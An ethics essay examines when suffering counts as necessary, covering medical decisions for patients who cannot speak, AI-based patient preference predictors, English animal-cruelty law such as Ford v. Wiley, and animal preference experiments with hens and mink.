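Doctors' general duty to benefit patients, known as beneficence, differs from a duty to reduce suffering because it allows enough happiness to make up for pain. A doctor might urge a dying woman to bear three painful weeks so that she can see her daughter's wedding. Opponents of euthanasia sometimes argue this way, saying that the last weeks of life can reconcile families or deepen someone's faith. A strict duty to minimise unwanted suffering rules this argument out, because joy at the wedding can't make up for painful weeks the woman doesn't want.

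Under the endorsement criterion, the woman decides for herself whether being at the wedding is worth the pain. If she decides it is, her doctor shouldn't try to talk her out of it.

A duty to reduce suffering is also narrower than a right to die. Oregon's assisted dying law requires a prognosis of six months or less but doesn't require any suffering, so a comfortable patient can qualify. Relieving suffering isn't a reason to let her qualify, though giving her control over her death may be a good one.

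In *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, Kious (2025) doubts that emotional suffering adds much to what people owe each other. He imagines two men with identical heart attacks, one terrified and the other calm after years of meditation, and only one treatment room. The terrified man is suffering more, but Kious thinks the calm man would have a fair complaint if the doctor treated the terrified man first for that reason. He thinks distress mainly alerts people to the loss of other things they care about, and that those losses are what matter morally.

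The Canadian figures fit this view fairly well. Practitioners listed loss of meaningful activities for over 95% of MAID recipients, but poorly controlled pain, or worry about it, for fewer than 60%. If Kious is right, it is hard to see why a despairing carpenter should qualify when an equally disabled but calm one does not. His argument is less persuasive about severe physical pain, which is bad for a patient whatever else she has lost.

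### Why a refusal counts for more than an acceptance

When the carpenter says his pain is intolerable, other people have a reason to relieve it. He doesn't need medical knowledge to be right about how bad it is. When a man with cancer in his bones says he can live with the pain, that is a reason not to force treatment on him, but it doesn't show that the pain is necessary. He may not know that a single session of radiotherapy often eases such pain, so his nurse should still tell him.

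The "only if" half of the criterion is also safer to act on than the "if" half, at least when acting on it means offering help. A patient who is offered relief from pain he would have come to accept anyway loses very little. But if a nurse takes a stoical patient's acceptance as proof that his pain is necessary, she may leave him in agony that she could have treated.

But if a patient rejects her suffering, that is a reason for others to try to relieve it, and doesn't show that death is the right way to do so. The Ontario woman's rejection of her suffering was first a reason to find her another flat. Wrongly acting on a patient's judgment is also worse when the proposed relief is death, because she can't change her mind six months later. So a patient's word should be enough to get her pain relief, a home visit or a better wheelchair, but it is reasonable to require a second opinion, a waiting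 period and a real offer of alternatives before an assisted death.

Whether the patient must also accept one of those alternatives depends on what it would involve. The Canadian test seems right about a fifth operation, which the carpenter has good reason to dread. It is less convincing if he refuses a tablet with few side effects and can't say why. A doctor could then fairly ask him to try it for a month first.

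## Infants, people with dementia and patients who cannot communicate

Unlike the carpenter, who can say that his pain is intolerable, a two-month-old baby can only cry. She can't endorse anything she suffers in her first years, so the criterion, read literally, makes all of it unnecessary. That includes the sting of her whooping cough vaccination, so a system told to minimise unnecessary suffering would cancel the vaccination.

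If suffering counted as necessary unless the person rejected it on reflection, all of a baby's suffering would count as necessary, including the pain of an operation without anaesthetic. Babies can't reject suffering on reflection any more than they can endorse it. If crying counted as rejection, the pain of a vaccination would again count as unnecessary, because babies cry at the needle too.

Somebody else has to judge whether an infant's suffering is necessary, and the same is true for many people with dementia or severe brain injuries. Even a careful proxy replaces the patient's endorsement with another standard, and the choice of standard can determine what happens to the patient.

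### Three ways to judge for someone else

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the two main legal standards, best interests and substituted judgment. A third possibility is to predict whether the patient will later approve.

| Standard | What the proxy tries to find out | What the proxy needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | What would be best for the patient | What each option would do to her, and what makes a life go well for her |
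| Substituted judgment | What she would choose now if she were able to | What she valued before, and how she would have applied it to this situation |
| Predicted later endorsement | Whether she will be glad of the decision once she can judge it | Whether she will ever be able to judge, how she will change, and whether the decision would itself produce her approval |

Substituted judgment is the closest to the endorsement criterion, because the proxy tries to decide as the patient would. Doctors and courts usually prefer it for patients who were once competent. They start with any advance directive, which is a patient's instructions for a time when she can't decide. They turn to best interests when nobody knows what the patient valued or when she has never been competent.

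For a newborn, only the best-interests standard makes sense, because she has no values from which a proxy could reconstruct a choice, as substituted judgment requires. An older child who can't follow a medical explanation may still care about things that affect her interests. If she loves dancing, a proxy who ignored this when choosing between two operations on her leg would judge her interests badly.

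### Surgery on newborns

Into the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic. Jeffrey Lawson, born very prematurely in 1985, had an operation on a blood vessel near his heart after doctors gave him a drug that stopped him moving but did not relieve pain. His mother, Jill Lawson, learned this only after his death and told the press in 1986.

Some doctors thought that a newborn's nervous system was too immature to feel pain, or that pain didn't matter if the baby wouldn't remember it. Others feared that anaesthetics would kill such fragile patients. If anaesthetics were that dangerous, the pain was instrumentally necessary, because nothing less painful would have kept the babies alive.

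In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a trial of 16 preterm babies who needed the same kind of operation as Jeffrey Lawson. All received nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, and a paralysing drug. Half, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The babies without fentanyl had much larger rises in adrenaline, other stress hormones and blood sugar, and more problems with circulation and metabolism after the operation.

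Eight babies in each group were too few to show whether fentanyl saved lives. Stress hormones are also an indirect measure of pain, since an unconscious patient's body can react to a scalpel. But the trial weakened the safety argument, because the babies with stronger pain relief did better. The American Academy of Pediatrics stated the same year that doctors should not withhold anaesthesia from newborns merely because of their age. In Anand and Paul Hickey's 1992 trial of newborns having heart surgery, none of the 30 under deep opioid anaesthesia died, compared with four of the 15 under lighter anaesthesia.

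Anaesthesia for newborn surgery is now standard, but doctors still know little about how best to provide it. Van der Heijden and Frykholm, in *Anesthesia Practices for Preterm Infants*, found that practice varied widely even among the Nordic countries, and that anaesthetists relied mostly on their own experience and local custom. Comfort can also conflict with safety. According to *Fentanyl Exposure Is Associated with Adverse Respiratory Outcomes in Ventilated Preterm Neonates*, the only multicentre trial of continuous fentanyl for preterm babies on ventilators found that it reduced pain from procedures during the first three days, but not the prolonged pain of being on a ventilator. More of the babies given fentanyl still needed a ventilator after a week.

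A doctor deciding whether to give such a baby fentanyl has to weigh her pain now against possibly a few extra days on a machine. The baby can't say which is worse, and her parents can only give their own opinion about what is best for her.

### Approval without any memory

Suppose a 40-year-old man learns that surgeons operated on him as a newborn without anaesthetic. He is glad to be alive and says the pain doesn't bother him, because he doesn't remember it. If his later approval counts as endorsement, his pain was necessary under this criterion, even if a safe dose of fentanyl would have prevented it.

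People usually defer to someone who has suffered partly because she knows what it was like, but this man doesn't know. He can read his medical file, but so can others, and his opinion of how much the operation hurt is no better than theirs. He does have some authority over whether the operation was worth having, because he is living the life it saved. It is therefore best to ask him about the operation and the missing anaesthetic separately, as with the medallist and her weigh-ins. Even if he is indifferent to the missing anaesthetic, that doesn't show that the pain served any purpose.

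A baby can also forget an event and still be affected by it. In 1997 Anna Taddio and colleagues compared how baby boys reacted to a routine vaccination at four to six months. Uncircumcised boys reacted least, boys circumcised with a numbing cream reacted more, and boys circumcised with a placebo cream reacted most. But the case for anaesthetic doesn't depend on lasting effects, because an hour of agony is bad for a baby during that hour.

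Predicted approval works well enough for vaccination, since most adults are glad they didn't catch whooping cough as babies. It works less well when the decision shapes the adult who will judge it. A deaf baby who gets a cochlear implant may grow up glad to hear, while the same baby, raised without one among people who sign, may grow up glad to be deaf. Since each decision may lead the adult to approve of it, predicted approval can't show which is better.

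Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, call such preferences self-reinforcing. They think predicted approval can inform a judgment about a child's best interests, but can't support substituted judgment as it does for adults, because a young child has no earlier competent self to respect. One of their examples is based on Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, later changed her mind, and at eighteen was glad she had. If she had died without the transplant, she would not have lived to regret refusing it.

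The criterion has the same gap for newborns. *Prediction of peri-operative mortality in care of preterm children in non-cardiac surgery* reports 24 deaths among 278 preterm babies who had anaesthesia at one centre. Those 24 babies will never be able to endorse or reject what they went through, but they needed pain relief as much as the survivors did.

### Margo

Ronald Dworkin's best-known case concerns a person whose two sets of wishes conflict. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts how a medical student, Andrew Firlik, got to know Margo, a woman with advanced dementia, and described her as "one of the happiest people I have known". In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing everything except palliative treatment if she developed dementia, and that she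 now has an infection that antibiotics would cure.

Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or avoiding boredom, from critical interests, which are met when what a person values comes about. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies. Margo's critical interests included not ending her life in dementia. She can no longer form new ones, so Dworkin thinks the old ones are still hers and matter more than her present pleasures.

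Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replies that treatment can affect only Margo's present and future, so her doctors should do what is good for her as she is now. Dresser adds that people often sign directives knowing little about what dementia is like, and Margo can't revise her instructions as a competent person could after learning more. In earlier work Dresser suggested, more radically, that dementia may change someone so much that the patient is no longer the person who signed the directive. If so, the signer had no more right to refuse the antibiotics than a stranger would.

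The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska agrees with Dworkin that autonomy matters but thinks it depends on holding values rather than on being able to act on them unaided. Acting on values takes memory and planning, which Alzheimer's disease destroys fairly early, but a man in the middle stages may forget which day his daughter visits and still think that family comes first. On Jaworska's view, he has the authority to set the direction of his care, and a proxy should do the planning that he can't. This helps Margo only if she still values things, rather than merely enjoying them. In later work Jaworska argues that even a patient who no longer values anything may have an interest in staying alive that outweighs her earlier wish for a dignified ending.

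Margo is an easy case for a rule about suffering because she isn't suffering. Dworkin may have good reasons for withholding the antibiotics, but they don't include sparing her pain.

### Distress that the earlier self accepted

The reverse of Margo's case is harder for the criterion. A retired judge with failing kidneys signs a directive asking her doctors to keep her alive on dialysis even if she becomes confused and frightened. She has thought about it carefully and nobody has pressured her. Five years later she has dementia, and three times a week she spends four hours on dialysis, crying and trying to pull out the needles while a nurse holds her arm.

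If her earlier endorsement still counts, her terror is necessary. Dworkin's account seems to support this, since staying alive was among her critical interests, though he also accepts that she has an experiential interest in not being terrified. Dresser would consider how dialysis affects her now, and Jaworska would ask what she still values. If she is delighted whenever her grandson comes and worries about him between visits, dialysis serves something she cares about today, and her reaction to the needles may be more like a child's at the dentist. If she values nothing in this way now, dialysis serves only a plan she no longer shares.

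The judge's endorsement was a prediction, because she agreed to a fear she had never felt, in a condition she had never been in. Nobody will ever be able to ask her whether it was worth it. Odysseus also told his crew in advance to ignore him when he begged to be untied near the Sirens, but they untied him afterward, and he could then say whether it had been worth it.

Her directive is a good reason to start dialysis and to work hard at making it bearable, with a sedative, shorter sessions or her daughter beside her, but it doesn't justify leaving her terrified when something would calm her. If nothing does, the doctors should probably stop, at least once it is clear that the distress won't pass. The drawback is that she can't fully bind her later self, which is what she was trying to do.

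Proxies also need some restraint, because they often discount directives for worse reasons than a patient's distress. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) describes a survey in which 5,965 people made treatment recommendations for hypothetical patients. When a directive requested life-sustaining treatment, they recommended it for 66.3% of patients without dementia but only 41.0% of those with dementia, with other features of the cases held constant. Many were presumably acting on their own view of life with dementia. Anyone who wants to override the judge's directive should have to cite her distress, not just her diagnosis.

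### Patients who seemed unaware

Some patients appear to have no wishes because they can't move. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) studied 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres. They asked patients to do something such as imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and looked for matching brain activity with a scanner, electrodes on the scalp or both. Of the 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands, 60 (about one in four) showed matching brain activity.

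Some of the 241 patients could follow an object with their eyes, so not all had seemed unconscious. Among those doctors had classed as in a coma or a vegetative state, the published percentages work out at about 28 out of 140, or one in five. The rate also varied from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tests and recruited patients differently, so the proportion of such patients who are aware may not be exactly a quarter everywhere.

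However, the tests miss many aware people. Among 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, only 43 showed a response in the brain tests. The tasks require several minutes of concentration, and the researchers had set a strict threshold to avoid false positives. So a positive result is good evidence that a patient understands, but a negative result is only weak evidence that the patient does not.

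A patient can understand an instruction without suffering, and none of the 60 patients said how they felt. Researchers have managed to question a few patients. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues reported that one man answered simple questions by imagining tennis for "yes" and walking around his house for "no", and got five out of six right. Two years later Adrian Owen's team asked Scott Routley, a Canadian whom doctors had considered vegetative for over a decade, whether he was in pain. His brain activity indicated that he wasn't.

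One yes-or-no answer is much less than reflective endorsement. Routley's answer didn't show whether he had considered his situation as a whole or what he thought about being kept alive. But it was better evidence than anyone's guess about whether he needed a painkiller. Until someone has such an answer, it is safer to treat an unresponsive patient as though she may feel pain, and to explain each procedure to her before starting it.

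### How people with locked-in syndrome rate their lives

People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, when Jacob Gipson and colleagues asked healthy people to imagine being locked in, 35.8% said they would want doctors to stop treating them, and another 38.9% were unsure.

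In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) asked 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their own lives. The scale ran from −5, for the worst period they had ever had, to +5, for the best period before they became ill. Of the 65 patients with usable answers, 47 gave a rating of zero or higher, which the researchers counted as happy, and 18 gave a negative one. The typical happy patient answered +3 and the typical unhappy one −4.

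Of the other 103 patients, 77 never replied, and the researchers excluded 26 who left out important answers. Those 26 were in more pain than the patients who remained in the study. The share of members who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all the missing patients were unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. The true figure is probably somewhat below the 72% that Bruno and colleagues found, because miserable people may be less willing to fill in a questionnaire about their happiness. Patients also needed a helper to write down their answers, and it is probably hard to tell a spouse, by blinking, that you are miserable.

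Patients who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier, perhaps because people adapt or because the unhappy ones die sooner. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a study that followed 39 patients for six years and found that quality of life stayed the same or improved for nearly three-quarters of them. This is better evidence that happiness can last, though it also leaves out patients who died during the study.

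Happy patients also don't necessarily endorse everything done to keep them alive. Only about half of the happy patients in Bruno's survey wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Four of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

Outsiders tend to think these patients' lives as a whole are worse than the patients themselves find them, as Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) note of relatives and caregivers in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*. Outsiders can also overlook suffering they could relieve. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those had not told clinical staff about it. A doctor may therefore be wrong to assume that such a patient would rather be dead, or that she is comfortable because she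 hasn't complained.

Bruno and colleagues suggest that newly locked-in patients who ask to die should first have time to reach a stable view of their lives, which may take a year. That is reasonable, provided someone treats their pain and anxiety during that time.

### Predicting a patient's wishes from her own writing

When nobody can ask the patient, her relatives have to guess what she would want, and they are often wrong. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) puts relatives' accuracy only slightly above chance. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a review that found relatives wrong in at least a third of cases.

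Annette Rid and David Wendler had already proposed predicting a patient's choice from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on what other people like her want. Earp and colleagues therefore propose fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further) on the patient's own emails, medical records, social media posts and answers to questionnaires. Her family and doctors could then use the model to predict what she would want. Ideally she would have given permission for this while she was well.

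*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) presents a dilemma as its main objection to models fine-tuned on a patient's writing. If a woman emailed her sister that she would never want a feeding tube, her family can read the email and doesn't need a model. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing and express them in her style. Her family couldn't tell which answers were based on what she wrote. Fine-tuning also discards the date of a remark and whether she was joking. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search her writing and show the family the original passages with their dates.

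The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because evidence can be relevant without being decisive. A man might never mention feeding tubes but complain for years about his father's time in intensive care, refuse two operations and give up driving rather than accept help. A model might combine these clues better than his grieving son, but the son should still be able to see them. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to their critics that a predictor could cite an old email as the reason for its prediction. If it did so reliably, and the family could open the email, it would be quite close to what Marchegiani wants.

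Tests so far have relied on survey answers and sample choices, not on years of a patient's own writing:

- *Machine Learning–Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation. The models were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' partners. How impressive this is depends on how many people wanted resuscitation, because if 65% did, always guessing "yes" would score 65%.
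- Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices between treatments. In one experiment its accuracy rose from 53% to 64% as it saw ten sample answers instead of five, and then levelled off. GPT-4 is an old model by now, so newer ones may do better.
- The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but gives no sample size. The prototype learns from a person's answers to structured scenarios.

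All of these people could answer for themselves, so researchers could check predictions against their answers. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who has lost the ability to decide, and that a patient who recovers may no longer think as she did before. They reasonably reply that guesses by relatives have the same problem. People's wishes also change, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

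A more accurate model could even do more harm to someone who has just become locked in. Her emails date from when she was healthy, and may well include a remark that she would rather die than live like that. A model that reproduced her old opinion perfectly would meet the standard of substituted judgment, but might be a poor guide to what she would think two years later. Earp and others have proposed a "digital life model" that would also use data on how similar people's views changed once they were in such a situation. However accurate the model, her doctors would still have to decide whether her earlier view or her predicted later one should count. Since withdrawing treatment is irreversible, they should first look for any way of asking her, and give her time to find out what her new life is like.

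## Animals and the law of unnecessary suffering

Unlike a locked-in patient, who may one day be able to communicate by blinking what she thinks of her life, a hen can never tell us what it thinks of its own. English law has nevertheless forbidden people to cause animals "unnecessary suffering" for more than a century, so courts have had to decide what the phrase means for creatures that can't endorse anything.

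The current rule for England and Wales is section 4 of the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*. According to UNEP's *Animal welfare Act* (2006), the Act covers vertebrates other than those living in the wild, and leaves research animals mostly to a separate law. Someone commits an offence by making a protected animal suffer unnecessarily if he knew, or ought to have known, that his conduct was likely to make it suffer. In deciding whether the suffering was unnecessary, a court considers, among other things:

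- whether he could reasonably have avoided or reduced it
- whether he complied with the relevant laws, licences and codes of practice
- whether he had a legitimate purpose, such as benefiting the animal or protecting a person, property or another animal
- whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose
- whether a reasonably competent and humane person would have acted as he did

A vet who sets a dog's broken leg hurts the dog for its own benefit, and the pain is small compared with that benefit. If she neglects to give a painkiller, she causes some pain that a competent vet would have avoided.

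The list doesn't include what the animal would accept, and most of the purposes that matter in practice are human ones. The official notes to the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* give the example of a horse that suffers while police use it to control a riot, which a court may well consider necessary for protecting people or property. The section doesn't apply to killing an animal in an "appropriate and humane manner", so a farmer who has a healthy bullock slaughtered humanely doesn't have to show that anyone needs the beef. Under a 2019 amendment, people who hurt a police dog can't plead that they were protecting themselves if an officer was using the dog reasonably. Self-protection then gives way to police work, and the dog's pain counts as unnecessary partly because the dog was working for the police.

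### Sawing off horns in Norfolk

The leading case, *Ford v. Wiley*, is much older than the Act. According to the judgment, as published by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, a Norfolk farmer named Wiley had the horns of 32 oxen sawn off close to the skull in October 1888. His men fixed each animal's head between two posts and used an ordinary saw. One of them said that people could have heard the animals a mile off and that he would never do it again. Hornless cattle sold for up to two pounds more each, and Wiley could fit more of them into a yard. The local magistrates acquitted him, but in 1889 two High Court judges held that they should have convicted.

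The judges thought the operation was avoidable. Cutting off only the tips of the horns would have stopped the oxen goring each other, almost painlessly, and a farmer who wanted hornless cattle could buy a naturally hornless breed. Farmers in most of England had managed without the practice for decades. The judges also thought two pounds was far too little to justify such agony. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, insisted that the benefit must justify the suffering even when no gentler method exists, because there must be "proportion between the object and the means".

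Wiley's belief that the operation was justified was not a defence. Mr Justice Hawkins accepted that a reasonable mistake about the facts might excuse someone, but not a mistaken belief that the law allowed the act. An owner therefore can't make an animal's suffering necessary by believing it is, whereas under the endorsement criterion a sufferer's considered approval would be enough.

Human purposes still set the standard for necessity. Coleridge said that pain could be necessary if an animal couldn't otherwise reach its full development or "be fitted for its ordinary use". He considered the castration of bulls lawful because farmers in England couldn't keep them otherwise. An animal's "ordinary use" is whatever people ordinarily use it for, so the bull's pain counts as necessary because it makes the bull easier for people to keep.

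An Irish court held in 1885 that dishorning cattle was lawful. One of its judges reasoned that pain was not unnecessary if it helped owners get cattle ready for slaughter faster or more cheaply. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, a Norfolk MP complained in 1891 that five Irish judges had just reached the same conclusion, as three Scottish judges had before them. The operation therefore counted as necessary in Dublin but not in Norwich. The judges broadly agreed that it hurt, although some thought the pain brief. They disagreed mainly about how much weight to give a farmer's profit.

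Under one narrower rule, English law gives no weight to profit. Farmers may keep an animal only if they can reasonably expect, given how it was bred, that it can live without harm to its health or welfare. In *Humane League UK v Secretary of State* (2024), which concerned chickens bred to grow very fast, the Court of Appeal explained that this means comparing the animal with others of its species that were not bred that way. If the breeding itself causes harm that better housing can't prevent, higher productivity doesn't justify keeping the animal, though minor or brief effects don't count. The court did not decide whether keeping the chickens is lawful, because the scientific evidence was in dispute.

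### What hens and mink will work for

Animals can't approve of an episode of suffering, but they can choose between two places, and since the 1970s scientists have used these choices to improve animals' housing. A British government committee had condemned fine "chicken wire" as a floor for caged hens and recommended a heavier mesh. When Barry Hughes and Arthur Black let hens choose between the two in 1973, the hens slightly preferred the chicken wire (Fraser and Matthews, *Preference and Motivation Testing*, 1997).

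In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), the zoologist Marian Dawkins found that hens with free access to a battery cage and a large indoor pen showed no preference between them. Hens did prefer an outdoor run to the cage, but those that had always lived in cages tended to choose the cage at first, until they had spent a few minutes outside. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (1981), Dawkins found that hens cared more about the floor than about space, and would enter a cage so small that they could hardly turn round if it had litter to scratch in.

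A hen that chooses the tiny cage with litter over a bigger cage with a wire floor shows only that she prefers it to the alternative, not that she accepts life in it. The experiment would give the same result whether both cages were miserable or both were perfectly comfortable. She also can't turn down both cages, whereas the college athletes could at least imagine playing for a different coach.

Dawkins therefore proposed using a method from economics. If shoppers keep buying bread when its price doubles, bread matters more to them than something they stop buying. Researchers can similarly make an animal work harder for different things and see which ones it keeps working for. When the number of plate presses pigs needed to get food rose from one to as many as 30, they pressed more and got about as much food as before. They didn't make the same effort for the company of another pig.

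*Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, 2001) used this method to test the fur industry's claim that the good health of farmed mink shows they have adapted to cages. Each of the 16 mink lived in a standard farm cage with doors it could push through to reach seven compartments. One compartment had a pool, another had a nest site filled with hay, and others had toys, a tunnel or nothing. The researchers added weights of 0 to 1.25 kilograms to the doors, keeping each weight for a week.

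The mink worked hardest for the pool. Science News' *Consumer survey* reports that over the whole experiment they pushed 17% more weight to reach it than to reach the hay, their second choice. The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one compartment at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by about 34% when they couldn't swim and by 50% when they had no food, but it didn't rise when they lost the hay or the empty compartment.

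The manuscript *The welfare of fur-farmed mink* describes the animals' responses to losing the pool and losing food as indistinguishable, which seems too strong. The reported difference (t = 2.47 with 14 animals) would normally count as significant, and even a nonsignificant result in so few animals wouldn't show that the responses were equal. But the experiment weakens the industry's argument, because these mink worked hard to swim even though they came from more than seventy generations of captive animals.

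It is less clear that a farmed mink misses a pool it has never seen. According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, the mink in the experiment had no earlier experience of open water and had two days of free access before they had to work for it. Their cortisol may show how they felt about losing something they had discovered. How hard an animal works for something can also mislead, since animals in bare cages may enjoy having a task, according to *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*.

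Animals also choose based on their immediate desires. Some farmers use nest boxes that trap a hen when she goes in to lay and may hold her for hours without food or water, yet hens keep going in. A person who did that might have decided that the nest was worth the wait, but Fraser and Matthews explain that a hen is probably just acting on her urge to nest. In Frankfurt's terms she is a wanton, so even a perfect test could measure only how strongly she wants something.

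### Animals that refuse

Some philosophers think researchers should take an animal's refusal into account even though it can't consent. Kantin and Wendler (2015), in *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?*, distinguish two kinds of reason for this. One is the animal's welfare, since a monkey that struggles is probably frightened or in pain. The other is respect for the animal as an agent with preferences about what happens to it. This second reason applies to fewer species.

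In a talk described by Dalhousie University (2016), Andrew Fenton compares research animals with children. He draws on the view in paediatric ethics that a child's objection can end her part in research that won't benefit her, even if she is too young to agree to it. An animal objects in this sense if it finds the procedure distressing or won't cooperate, even if it doesn't understand the experiment. This resembles the rule that a gymnast crying in the splits should be able to stop. The limitation to research that doesn't benefit the subject matters because animals also object to care that benefits them, as most cats do at the vet.

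Trainers can make refusal easier to express. They reward a monkey for holding out its arm for a blood sample instead of pinning it down, and let it pull the arm back and walk away. Fenton suggests that when such training gives an animal some understanding of what will happen, it starts to make sense to talk about consent.

Training can also stop an animal from refusing without removing what it objected to, so if no animal in a laboratory ever refuses, the reason may be either very gentle procedures or very effective training. *A new strategy for animal research* lists three ways scientists can respond to an animal's dissent: override it, train the animal so that it doesn't arise, or change the research. A hungry monkey will hold out its arm if that is the only way to get grapes. Its cooperation is stronger evidence of willingness if it gets the same food whether or not it takes part, and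 if it sometimes leaves.

Taking animals' refusal seriously would end a lot of research, since few animals would willingly accept an infection or a brain implant. A scientist who thinks the results will save lives can reply that a mouse's struggling shows that the procedure is bad for the mouse, which the law already requires her to weigh. The paper on dissent offers her a more practical reason to consider refusal, which is that doing so might improve the poor record of animal experiments in predicting what works in people.

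### Surgery, farming and predation

Taken literally, the endorsement criterion implies that all animal suffering is unnecessary, and so is all suffering by babies. One could avoid this by judging necessity by the animal's own good instead of endorsement, or by applying the criterion only to beings that can reflect and using a different rule for the rest.

Korsgaard gives the most detailed account of the standard of the animal's own good. An animal that runs from something frightening can't ask whether its fear is a good reason to run, so it can't endorse or reject anything on reflection. But Korsgaard (2011) argues in *Interacting with Animals* that when a person decides some goal isn't worth suffering for, she is treating her suffering as bad because it is bad for her. She can't be basing that decision on respect for her own choice, because she hasn't chosen yet. Suffering is bad for a cow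 too, so Korsgaard thinks consistency requires people to count the cow's suffering as well.

Korsgaard concludes that people may interact with animals only in ways the animals would plausibly consent to if they could. By this she means arrangements that are fair, benefit both sides and let the animals live something like their own sort of life. A cow that could weigh up an offer would be so unlike a real cow that nobody knows what it would want. Someone therefore has to judge whether the arrangement is fair and beneficial, including what is good for the animal, as a proxy does for a newborn.

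Suppose a cat has a badly broken leg. On the literal reading, a system that refused to cause any unnecessary suffering would leave the leg alone. If it minimised the total instead, it could operate, since the untreated leg would hurt more, but it would do better still by killing the cat painlessly. These results are a strong reason to reject the literal reading. On Korsgaard's view, the vet should normally operate, because a creature's good is to live and function well. In *Précis of fellow creatures* (2022), a summary of her 2018 book *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard says that life itself is the good. If the criterion covers only beings that reflect, it doesn't apply to the cat, and the vet needs another standard, such as the cat's own good.

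These standards differ more sharply on farming. Raising a bullock comfortably and killing it painlessly would satisfy the literal reading, because the animal hardly suffers, and would also satisfy the 2006 Act. Korsgaard thinks it is still wrong to kill the bullock for food, since no animal would plausibly agree to that, though she would perhaps allow people to take wool, milk or eggs from animals they kept well. She also rejects the weighing that the Act requires. She thinks everything good is good *for* someone, so a diner's pleasure can't outweigh the bullock's loss, because the total isn't better for anyone.

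If that last argument works, it also makes it hard to say why a vet with one dose of painkiller and two injured dogs should give it to the dog in more pain. Korsgaard answers that choosing that dog may still make sense as long as helping one doesn't harm the other. People can accept her conclusions about farms without accepting this theory. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, disputes some of the book's central ideas but agrees that people should change much of what they do to animals, especially in farming.

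The literal reading also goes badly wrong when applied to predation. A zebra doesn't endorse being eaten, so on that reading a sufficiently powerful system should stop lions from hunting. It would then have to control how many zebras were born, and would soon be managing the savannah like a zoo. Korsgaard objects that changing animals' natures so extensively doesn't benefit them, because it amounts to replacing them with other animals. She also thinks morality concerns how people treat animals rather than how to perfect the world, so people should stop being predators themselves but don't have to change lions.

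This is a good argument against redesigning lions, but it applies less to a ranger who finds a zebra dying slowly after the lions have gone. He could shoot the zebra without changing any animal's nature. Whether he should depends on what is good for that zebra, and its inability to endorse anything is irrelevant.

The most sensible option is to apply the criterion only to beings that can reflect, and to judge whether other animals' suffering is necessary by what is good for them. People will still disagree about how far human needs can override that good, as the judges did over dehorning.

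### The cow that wants to be eaten

In *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), Douglas Adams imagined an animal to which the criterion would apply, a cow that comes to the table and recommends parts of itself to the diners. NHSEB's *The Cow at the End of the Universe*, a case for an ethics competition, explains that the cow was bred to be highly intelligent and to want, more than anything, to be eaten. It has been force-feeding itself for months. Arthur Dent calls it heartless to eat an animal that is inviting him to, and he orders a green salad instead. His companion Zaphod argues that eating the cow is "better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten".

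Zaphod has a point when he says that eating an animal that wants to be eaten is better than eating one that doesn't, since an ordinary steak comes from an animal that would have run away if it could. Saunders and Harding, in *Eat me*, find it strange that Arthur was ready to eat meat until the animal spoke to him. Some of his discomfort may just be embarrassment at meeting the animal he was going to eat.

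The cow also passes most of the tests that people in similar positions fail. It knows what will happen to it, can explain its reasons, and isn't under pressure at the table. Unlike the wife who stayed with her contemptuous husband, it wants this for its own sake rather than enduring it for something else. If it finds months of force-feeding unpleasant, its endorsement makes that suffering necessary under the criterion as stated.

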